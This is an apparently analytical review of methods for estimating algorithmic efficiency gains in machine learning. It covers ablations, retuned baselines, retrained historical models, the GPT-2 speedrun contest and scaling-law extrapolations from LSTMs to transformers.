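In these experiments, multiplying the gains from the individual changes nearly gives their combined gain. The product is 5% too high for the smaller model and 7% too high for the larger one, and differences of that size may be noise. FlashAttention changes how a chip carries out the attention calculation but not the calculation itself, so its true gain in operations should be 1×. The 1.06× measured for the smaller model therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the noise.

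This doesn't contradict the result from Gundlach and colleagues. FlashAttention should have no effect on the number of steps, so the experiment effectively tests only one pair, layer normalization and rotary encoding. These two could work independently even if other parts of a transformer depend on each other.

The combined gain falls from 3.5× to 1.8× between the two sizes, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both runs also had the same number of steps, far fewer than the roughly 600,000 needed to finish training the full-size model.

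The researchers also tested two attention methods that they expected to help only at larger scales. Multi-query attention, which shares some of the attention calculation to save memory, had a gain of 0.67× in the smaller model and 0.93× in the larger one. The gain from sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens, rose from 0.52× to 0.96×. The paper presents this as evidence that the methods improve with scale. However, its figures for the larger model are inconsistent with its definition of gain. Both methods reached a lower loss than the plain model within 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1×.

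### Inventions that fail to transfer

These studies mostly cover inventions that the field went on to adopt, but many others did not help when retested. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed modifications in one codebase at Google. They tested them on a transformer with 223 million parameters, using the same training settings for nearly all of them. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

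The changes that helped were usually small, used more parameters or ran more slowly, or came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. SwiGLU and RMSNorm both helped, and both are now part of the modern transformer that Gundlach and colleagues ablated. To check for programming errors, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new versions were correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that a technique's benefit may depend heavily on implementation details. If so, a forecaster who multiplied the gains reported in the original papers would include many that disappear in other implementations.

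Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They scored each version by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance, and concluded that any gain below about half a percentage point could be luck. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only two modifications that were clearly better than the baseline.

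Their results also hint that some modifications have overlapping benefits. At 3 billion parameters, QK-norm, which normalizes numbers inside the attention calculation, raised the average score by 1.4 percentage points. Selective attention, which learns to ignore distracting tokens, raised it by 1.1 points. Using both raised it by only 1.2 points. This is what we would expect if the two were substitutes, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single run.

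A public contest offers a much larger set of combinations. In March 2026 OpenAI challenged participants to train the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes and train in under ten minutes on eight chips. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 1,430 of the entries and compared the average scores of those with and without each of 84 techniques. Most of the apparent gains shrank when they looked only at competitive entries. Strong systems may already get much of the same benefit from other techniques. A simpler explanation is that entries using a given technique tended to be better in other ways too. For example, techniques that appeared late in the contest were mostly added to systems that already had the earlier improvements. Telling these explanations apart would require controlled experiments.

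### Tuning

An ablation compares two systems at particular settings, and poor settings can hurt performance more than an old component does. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined a recipe that many earlier papers had used as their AdamW baseline. Tuning only its learning rate made training up to 2× as efficient. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have appeared to give a 2× gain if its inventors tuned it well and left the baseline untuned.

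Uneven tuning seems to have often exaggerated the gains from new optimizers. Earlier papers claimed that various new optimizers were 1.4× to 2× as efficient as AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, none was more than 1.4× as efficient as AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They also warn against comparing models partway through training, because the ranking can change as the learning rate falls. This is a concern for the nanoGPT experiments, which measured gains at the point where the improved model first matched the plain one.

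Using identical settings for both systems can also make a comparison unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Narang and colleagues kept settings fixed, as did Zhao and colleagues. This may have favoured the standard transformer, for which those settings were developed. Narang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a truly useful improvement shouldn't need special settings.

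They also tried to improve one of the failures, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of the 25 configurations they tried, only two beat its original result, and even the best was worse than an ordinary transformer. Poor tuning apparently explained only part of the failure.

The gain credited to AdamW can depend heavily on batch size, the number of text sequences that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that well-tuned SGD can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Gundlach and colleagues followed their advice, using a batch size of 64, and still measured a 1.67× gain for AdamW. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Large training runs need large batches to keep thousands of chips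 busy, so AdamW probably gives a leading developer far more than a 1.67× gain. Someone training a small model on one chip might gain almost nothing from it.

Tuning also makes it harder to use ablations to measure past progress. When researchers retune an old design with current knowledge, they may get a better model than its original developers could have trained. The measured gain then leaves out what the field has since learned about choosing settings, which is also algorithmic progress. An ablation can also overstate the gain if the old design is poorly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers well and put far less effort into LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might exist, and finding them would reduce the credit due to the transformer.

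Some gains hold up against a tuned baseline. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, small additions that mix information between neighbouring tokens, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The researchers tried two learning rates for each of the modified and standard models and kept the better result for each. The modified model matched the standard one's best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, with about 30% fewer tokens. This gain of roughly 1.4× showed no sign of shrinking across the three model sizes they tested.

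### Benefits that a compute measure misses

Some components matter mainly because they prevent training from failing. HybridNorm, one of the two successful modifications in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, normalizes before the attention step but after the feed-forward step in each layer. It beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 3 billion, training broke down in all three attempts, each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps. Different settings might have prevented this, but Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a known weakness of normalizing after a step, which gets worse as models gain layers.

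The same weakness applies to the 1.87× gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for normalizing beforehand. Normalizing afterward only wastes compute in a model with 3.6 million parameters, but it may prevent a much deeper model from training at all, in which case no finite compute-equivalent gain describes the benefit of switching.

Other improvements save time without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention produced almost no measured gain in the nanoGPT experiments, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A developer who pays for chips by the hour would count that as a 1.5× improvement.

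A small rise in loss can also accompany a large drop in a model's abilities. Zhao and colleagues tested sigmoid attention, which changes how a model weighs information from different tokens. It raised the loss by only 2.4%, so researchers running an ablation based on loss would have rated it slightly worse than the standard method. But the model's average benchmark score fell from 48% to 32%.

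## Retraining historical models and recipes

Retraining whole systems from different years measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. Ablations measure parts of a system separately, so researchers still have to work out how the gains combine. The measured gain from retraining still depends on the performance target researchers choose and how well they tune the older system.

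### Image classifiers

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained later designs from open-source code and counted the operations each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. By 2019, a design called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, which implies that the compute required halved about every 16 months.

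The compute for a training run is the number of passes over the images times the operations per pass, so each gain is the product of the changes in these two factors.

| Design | Total gain | Part from fewer operations per pass | Part from fewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 0.38× | 11× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 1.35× | 8.2× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 5.5× | 3.8× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 5.5× | 4.5× |
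| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 2.0× | 22× |

Dividing the 44× among inventions is much harder. The inventors of batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over a batch of images, had reported a 14× gain for a different accuracy target. GoogLeNet, whose designers credited its sparse connections, gained 4.3× over AlexNet. Those two figures alone multiply to 60×, more than the whole improvement. Hernandez and Brown suggest crediting sparsity with 4.3× of ShuffleNet v2's 25×, which leaves 5.8× for batch normalization and another invention together. When they removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, the network failed to learn. They warn that efficiency gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

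The measured gain also depends on details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The newer designs were originally tuned to do well at the end of training, and many of them passed AlexNet's accuracy exactly when their learning rate dropped. Smoothing out the drop often raised the measured gain by 2× to 4×, with little effect on final accuracy.

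Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object that the choice of target can determine the result. They estimated halving times for several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a model's first guess. The last column shows these halving times as yearly gains.

| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
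| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

No developer's compute needs fell 250,000-fold in a year. The figure is so large because 88% was about the best that any model could then achieve, and an older design might not reach it with any amount of compute. The choice of target matters much less at lower accuracies, where the halving time changes by only 13% between 60% and 80%. Hernandez and Brown also found little change when they repeated their measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, and got 17 months instead of 16. Estimates therefore depend most on the chosen target near the limit of what models can do, which is where someone forecasting a new capability would most want one.

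The choice of target doesn't explain why the two papers disagree. At AlexNet's accuracy, where the model's first guess is right about 63% of the time, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time under eight months, less than half the 16 months estimated from retraining. Their overall estimate is nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, so the retraining result is compatible with it.

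Retraining also misses inventions that make a level of performance possible for the first time. The 44× figure is measured from AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advantage over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think such advances are probably a larger part of progress than the gains they could observe. They guess that matching AlphaGo at the board game Go by scaling up DQN, a 2013 game-playing system, could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used.

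### Retuned older designs

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) showed how far credit can shift when researchers retune an old design. By 2016, two newer designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM at predicting text: the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search (NAS, for neural architecture search). Melis and colleagues tuned all three with an automatic program that adjusted learning rate, regularization and other settings over many trial runs. The table gives perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, for models with about 24 million parameters.

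| Design | As first published | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Going by the published figures, the newer designs appeared to improve perplexity by 13 or 14 points. After retuning, the LSTM was the best of the three, and a version with only 10 million parameters beat all the published results in the table. Melis and colleagues treat a difference of one point as reliable. The LSTM also did best on a second collection of text, and the designs performed about equally on a third.

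The retuned LSTM differed from the 2014 model in more than its settings. It used a newer form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't merely memorise. It also used one set of parameters for both reading and producing words. Removing either feature worsened perplexity by five or six points. Much of the field's progress between 2014 and 2017 came from these techniques and from tuning, not from the new designs. The comparison matched models by number of parameters, not by compute, and a single tuning search took about 1,500 trials.

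An experiment on a much older network supports the same conclusion. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques one after another. Its error rate fell by more than half with no extra data or compute. Replacing it with a miniature vision transformer, a more recent design, gave poor results at the same compute, so a researcher who tested the transformer only at 1989 levels of compute would have concluded that it was a step backwards.

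### Recipes crossed with datasets

Better training methods and better text have both contributed to the speed of progress in language models since GPT-2. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe (a model design with its optimizer and training settings) and a public corpus (a collection of training text). The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-linked web pages used for GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, which its developers had filtered with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

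The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they searched for the best split of compute between model size and amount of text, and they adjusted the learning rate to suit the recipe. Every model used the same tokenizer and was trained on passages of the same length. Because the training text differed, they compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the older one's score.

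At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes a 3.7× gain. The researchers describe the two as mostly independent. If that were true of compute savings, the two gains would multiply, but the joint gain the researchers measured is much smaller than the product. They report it only as a yearly rate, which the table extends over six years.

| | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
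| Newer recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Newer data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Product of the two | 1.87× | 44× |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57× | 15× |

Based on the researchers' figures, multiplying the separate gains overstates the joint gain by a factor of about three, though they do not make this comparison themselves. Noise could account for some of the discrepancy. It would be a little over two standard deviations if the errors in the three estimates were independent, and the researchers think their error bars for recipes are too narrow.

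The text of the write-up does not specify which corpus the researchers used to compare recipes, or which recipe they used to compare corpora, and the mismatch between the joint gain and the product of the separate gains means different things depending on those choices. If they started from the 2019 system and updated the recipe and the data separately, the mismatch means that the two are substitutes, so a developer with good data gains less from a good recipe. If they started from the 2025 system and reverted each separately, it means that the two are complements. If they measured the data gain with the old recipe and the recipe gain with the new data, the measurements would be successive steps from the 2019 system to the 2025 one, and their product should equal the joint gain, apart from noise and changes with scale.

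In the first case, data's credit depends heavily on the order of the changes. If the better data came first, it would get its full 12×, and the recipe would add only 1.25×. If the recipe came first, it would get 3.7×, and data would add 4.1×. Data's share of the total logarithmic gain would be 92% if it came first and 52% if it came second. Its Shapley share, the average of the two, would be 72%. Data gets the larger share in either order, but the experiment doesn't establish how much larger.

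The evidence for independence is a fit to the scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at a budget of about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP. A model that adds a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variance. A fit this good doesn't rule out a sizeable interaction. For example, suppose two changes each raise a score by 2 points, and both together raise it by 3. An additive model explains 95% of the variance among the four systems, although the joint effect is a quarter smaller than the sum. The researchers trained each of the 49 combinations only once, so some of the unexplained 12% is noise.

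Compute savings may not multiply even when score gains add exactly. Suppose that a new recipe adds 2 points, new data adds 4 and the two together add 6. To convert these gains into compute savings, a researcher reduces the budget of each improved system until its score drops to that of the old one. If every system loses 4 points each time its budget falls tenfold, the savings are 3.2×, 10× and 32×, and they multiply. But the system with both improvements might make better use of extra compute and so lose 6 points for each tenfold cut. Its saving would then be 10× instead of 32×.

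The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers point out. The largest runs used about ten million times less compute than the largest commercial ones. The researchers argue that better recipes contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, because they prevented training failures and memory shortages that don't occur with small models. If so, recipes contributed far more than 3.7×. The researchers also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for larger models.

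The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the contribution of data. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers explain that most of this material does little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or law might have ranked the corpora differently. Part of the 12× may reflect how closely newer corpora match this kind of test.

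### How much of the progress is data

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. He argues that developers have changed the basic design of language models fairly little since 2022 but have greatly changed their training data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. Developers now pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and they use strong models to generate more. Analysts usually count the gains from such data as algorithmic progress.

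In this argument, older models are like a child with no schooling, and newer ones are like an equally gifted child who has been drilled for one exam since birth. The second child will do much better on the exam but may know less about everything else. If this is right, progress would slow in any field where developers ran out of experts to pay or useful text to generate. But developers could keep improving models by identifying valuable skills they lack and producing data for those skills, one field after another.

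The experiment with recipes and corpora supports the argument, at least for small models and easy benchmarks. It is less clear that data explains the 22,000× gain Ho and colleagues estimated, because they measured how well models predict text (perplexity). Byrnes thinks expert-written data improves benchmark scores and practical usefulness but probably not perplexity. Training a model on mathematics problems, for example, may not help it predict ordinary web pages.

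Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is sceptical for a different reason. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, after training on under 10 billion tokens of newer text. The original model had probably processed about 100 billion, roughly ten times as many. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with the quantity held fixed, gave only a 2× to 4× gain, and attributes the rest to better use of data. OpenAI had gone over a much smaller corpus about ten times, and repeated text is less useful than fresh text. OpenAI also did not yet know the best ratio of text to model size.

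This objection applies less to the 12× figure from the crossed experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so the models trained on it had little need to repeat text. The higher figure may instead come from the choice of benchmarks, the smaller models or more recent filtering methods.

In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy's small open-source training program, nanochat, trained a model for $73 that had a higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests. The cost of reproducing GPT-2's performance therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

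Byrnes suggests that the 600× could be divided into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently and 8× from data. Byrnes chose numbers that multiply to 600 to show that such a total is plausible, and nobody measured them. The hardware figure assumes that computation per dollar improved by 30% a year. Gundlach compares the rental prices and peak speeds of a chip from 2019 and one from 2024, and finds an improvement of about 11× in only five years. When an analyst works backwards from a total, an error in one factor changes what is left for the others. Using Gundlach's figure would leave about 55× for the other three factors together, instead of 100×.

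### The GPT-2 speed contest

A public contest tracks how changes to a training recipe add up. In early 2024, Karpathy released a program that trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants try to match its loss in less time on the same eight chips. The target is a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, according to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository. By January 2025, contestants had cut the time to three minutes using rotary position encoding, the Muon optimizer, lower-precision arithmetic and many other changes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

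Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, set the current record of 6.7 seconds on 28 October 2026, about 400 times faster than the starting point. The previous record was 39.9 seconds. Earlier entries had left the computer's CPUs mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This change reduced the time by a factor of 6, slightly more than the combined speedup from all other records since January 2025.

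Each record builds on the one before, so their gains multiply to exactly the total. But each gain applies only at the time a contestant added the change, and it can disappear later. In Brunborg's list of records, partitioned hyperconnections, which add extra routes for information between layers, cut the time by 0.7%. Four records later, a contestant replaced them with something simpler and cut the time by a further 0.8%. Multiplying the gains would credit both adding this component and removing it.

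Many records also combine several changes. The entry that reached 39.9 seconds made changes including a new optimizer, a shallower model, a large table of token sequences and a faster way of running the training program. Together they cut the time by 41%, but the list gives no separate figures. Testing each change alone might not show how much it contributed, because optimizers and model designs can interact, according to *modded nanogpt remixed*, a set of simplified models derived from the contest. The contest records only successes, so it doesn't show how many ideas failed or how much work they took.

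Contestants compete on time, which can fall even when the number of operations doesn't. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training program, was enough to set one record, cutting the time by 2.4%. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in DawnBench, an older contest, reduced the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy by a factor of 184 in less than a year. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only 10× in four years. The rest of the cost reduction came from cheaper hardware and from using it more fully.

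For the GPT-2 contest, Gundlach asked AI systems to estimate how many operations each record used. Up to early 2026, nearly all the improvement came from needing fewer operations, and everything else contributed only about 1.1×. The starting program was already highly optimized, so there was little room for other gains. This result doesn't cover Brunborg's entry, which shifted work to idle processors. Looking up a continuation in a table takes almost no arithmetic, but building the table uses memory and processor time that a FLOP count would miss.

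The yearly rate also depends on the start date. Contestants cut the time by a factor of 31 between May 2024 and March 2026, which looks like more than 6× a year. But much of the early improvement came from applying techniques that other researchers had already published, so several years of progress appeared in the contest within a few months. Gundlach instead spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6× a year. The same method gives 1.8× a year for the 39.9-second record and 2.4× for Brunborg's 6.7 seconds, though these two figures measure time rather than operations. Brunborg's entry alone thus raised the estimated yearly rate since 2019 by about 30%.

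A second track of the contest uses a model of about 350 million parameters. Gundlach finds that gains there were similar to but slightly lower than those for the small model. Gundlach also finds that none of the contest's changes clearly becomes more valuable as models grow. Some changes may work only at one model size, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that certain changes are unlikely to scale.

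## Scaling experiments and gains that change with compute

Researchers test whether an invention becomes more or less valuable with scale by training models of many sizes with both the old and the new method, then fitting a scaling law to each. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They believe the switch explains most of the progress that their ablations did not account for. In experiments on other inventions, some gains grew with compute, some stayed constant and some shrank.

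### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models, which were their modern transformer, the retro transformer with its older components, and an LSTM of the kind used before 2017. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, so that every run would last long enough to reach the best loss possible for its compute. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes in each family and used a fitted trend to set it at the other sizes.

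They assumed an irreducible loss of 1.9 for all three families and fitted an exponent to the rest of the loss.

| Family | Scaling exponent | Removable loss eliminated by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

Most of the difference in slope arrived with the original transformer. Later changes to its components barely altered the exponent.

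The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its loss falls more steeply. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of about 4.4. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, because the fitted laws imply that an LSTM would need about 1.5×10¹⁸ FLOP to reach that loss, and the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the same laws give a gain of about 14×, so the runs themselves support a rise from about 8× to 14×.

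The result also depends on how well the researchers trained the LSTMs. They first tried the dropout settings that Melis and colleagues had recommended for small datasets. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the LSTM's fitted exponent, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the compute gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a loss of 5.3.

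The transformer exponent can be checked against independent results from Porian and colleagues, who used the same tokenizer and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale, and they acknowledge that better settings might change the LSTM's exponent as well as its loss.

### Dividing compute between model size and data

Their other large gain comes from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. With ten times the compute, a developer following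 the Kaplan rule would multiply model size by about 5.4 and text by 1.9, while one following the Chinchilla rule would multiply both by about 3.2.

Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan rule to details of the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues used small models and did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. They also raised the learning rate over the same number of steps at the start of every run, however short the run was.

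The cost of following the wrong rule depends on scale, as the longer form of the scaling law shows:

L = E + P · N^(−p) + Q · D^(−q)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and P, Q, p and q are fitted constants. D grows as C^0.5 under the Chinchilla rule but only as C^0.27 under the Kaplan rule, so under the Kaplan rule the last term falls slowly and eventually makes up most of the removable loss. The error was easy to miss because the two rules give similar results at budgets close to those Kaplan and colleagues tested. At larger budgets, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule keeps growing.

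Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from replacing the Kaplan rule with Chinchilla scaling instead of measuring it. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law is correct and that developers had followed the Kaplan rule exactly. At 1.3×10²² FLOP, the budget they assign to a leading model in 2023, the gain is 3.7×.

### The reconstructed total

Combining these gains, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 3,360× between 2012 and 2023 for a model at that budget. The switches to transformers and to the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this increase on a log scale, or about 1,270×. Dividing by the 3.7× gain from the Chinchilla rule leaves roughly 340× for replacing LSTMs with transformers that followed the Kaplan rule. The other 12% is a factor of about 2.65, which matches the 2× that the researchers assume for mixture-of-experts multiplied by the 1.33× they measured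 for the transformer's newer components.

The scaling experiments compared LSTMs with transformers that already had a good balance of size and data, so the transformers' measured advantage includes the 3.7× gain from the better balancing rule. The calculation separates that gain from the rest of the advantage without increasing the total.

The revised paper, from November 2026, gives a much lower total than the first version did a year earlier.

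| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Gain at a loss of about 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Factor still missing from the 22,000× of Ho and colleagues | 3.2× | 6.5× |

The gains at small scale rose slightly while the total fell by half, so the small-scale measurements evidently constrain the total only loosely.

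Neither total includes gains from better datasets or tokenizers. The researchers took rough figures for these from other papers, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers. Multiplying 3,360× by both gives about 16,000×, which is close to Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation is so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence.

### How far the fits can stretch

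Some of the uncertainty comes from choosing whether to fix the old method's budget or the new one's. The table applies the rounded scaling laws from the revised paper to several budgets. The paper does not include these calculations.

| Point of comparison | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Modern transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 1.4×10¹⁶ | 1.8×10¹⁵ | 7.9× |
| Largest LSTM run | 10¹⁷ | 7×10¹⁵ | 14× |
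| Loss of about 4.4 | 1.5×10¹⁸ | 5×10¹⁶ | 29× |
| LSTM given 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10¹⁹ | 2×10¹⁷ | 49× |
| LSTM given the 2023 budget | 1.3×10²² | 3.6×10¹⁹ | 365× |
| Transformer given the 2023 budget | 4.7×10²⁵ | 1.3×10²² | 3,600× |

At the 2023 budget, the gain is about 365× if the LSTM has that budget and about 3,600× if the transformer does. The larger number is how many times more compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 transformer. This estimate assumes that the LSTM's scaling law holds up to 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP, more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run.

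Dividing the published total by the 2× for mixture-of-experts gives a gain of about 1,680× for the same comparison, which lies between the two figures. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because an error of 0.0005 in each exponent could change either result by up to about a factor of two.

Errors in the exponents matter more. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents, 0.026, 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. This range depends on which point of the fitted lines stays fixed when their slopes change. With another choice of point, it is 17× to 2.16 million×.

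The narrower range is probably more realistic, because the measured losses constrain the lines near the tested budgets. Tilting the LSTM's line around its largest run gives a similar range, about 600× to 30,000×, for the switch from LSTMs to modern transformers. But a 25% error would not be surprising, since it amounts to 0.0065, less than half the spread among the transformer exponents that Porian and colleagues found.

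The LSTM's slope is also based on limited data. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues fitted each line to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The LSTM runs ended at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the slope came from a single order of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI describes the extrapolation from there to 10²³ FLOP as heroic, and notes that the relationship between gains and scale might itself change with scale.

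The assumption that LSTMs and transformers share an irreducible loss of 1.9 also matters more at large compute budgets. If LSTMs level off at a higher loss than transformers, then beyond some budget no amount of compute would let an LSTM match a transformer, so the gain has no finite value.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two other estimates of the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* finds a gain of 20× to 50× at an intermediate budget of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues find 60×. The fitted laws give 49× if the LSTM has a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP and about 220× if the transformer does. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the transformer's advantage reached several tens by 10¹⁹ FLOP, but much less certain that it later reached hundreds or thousands.

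The estimated gain also depends on the choice of 1.3×10²² FLOP for 2023. That figure comes from a trend across notable AI models, which Epoch AI notes reaches only about 10²³ FLOP by 2024 or 2025. The largest runs used far more. If the fits held at those budgets, the gain would grow 1.9× for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4× for every tenfold increase in the transformer's.

### Mixture-of-experts

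The reconstruction treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×. These models are hard to train at very small sizes, partly because the system that assigns tokens to subnetworks has to keep every subnetwork in use. Gundlach and colleagues therefore relied on published comparisons. Riquelme and colleagues had reported a gain slightly below 2×, and Muennighoff and colleagues had reported a larger one from a comparison that did not hold compute equal.

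Forethought argues that 2× is probably too low, citing the two scaling studies that found rising gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰. Replacing 2× with 7× in the reconstruction would raise the total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and using 20× would raise it to 33,600×, more than Ho and colleagues estimated for all algorithmic progress over the period.

One good reason not to make that substitution is that the two studies disagree, since the larger gain appears at the smaller budget. Another is that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers found better ways to increase the number of subnetworks only after 2023. A figure of 2× may therefore be about right for the models of that time, even if the same general idea gives a much larger gain today. This also makes it harder to credit progress to named inventions, because "mixture-of-experts" in 2021 and in 2026 are different methods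 with different gains.

### Optimizers

Muon and several other recent optimizers adjust whole blocks of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of such optimizers over AdamW shrank to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. Scaling laws they fitted to 16 of their runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

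They also found that the advantage grew when they trained a model of the same size on more text. The gain therefore seems to depend on how developers use extra compute as well as how much they have. A gain function that depends only on total compute leaves this out, unless developers keep dividing compute between model size and training text in the same way.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes such declines to poorly chosen settings. The best learning rate and weight decay change as a model gets wider, and the right adjustment differs between optimizers. Qiu and colleagues worked out rules for these adjustments and tested them on models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4× as efficient as AdamW across that range. When they scaled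 the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

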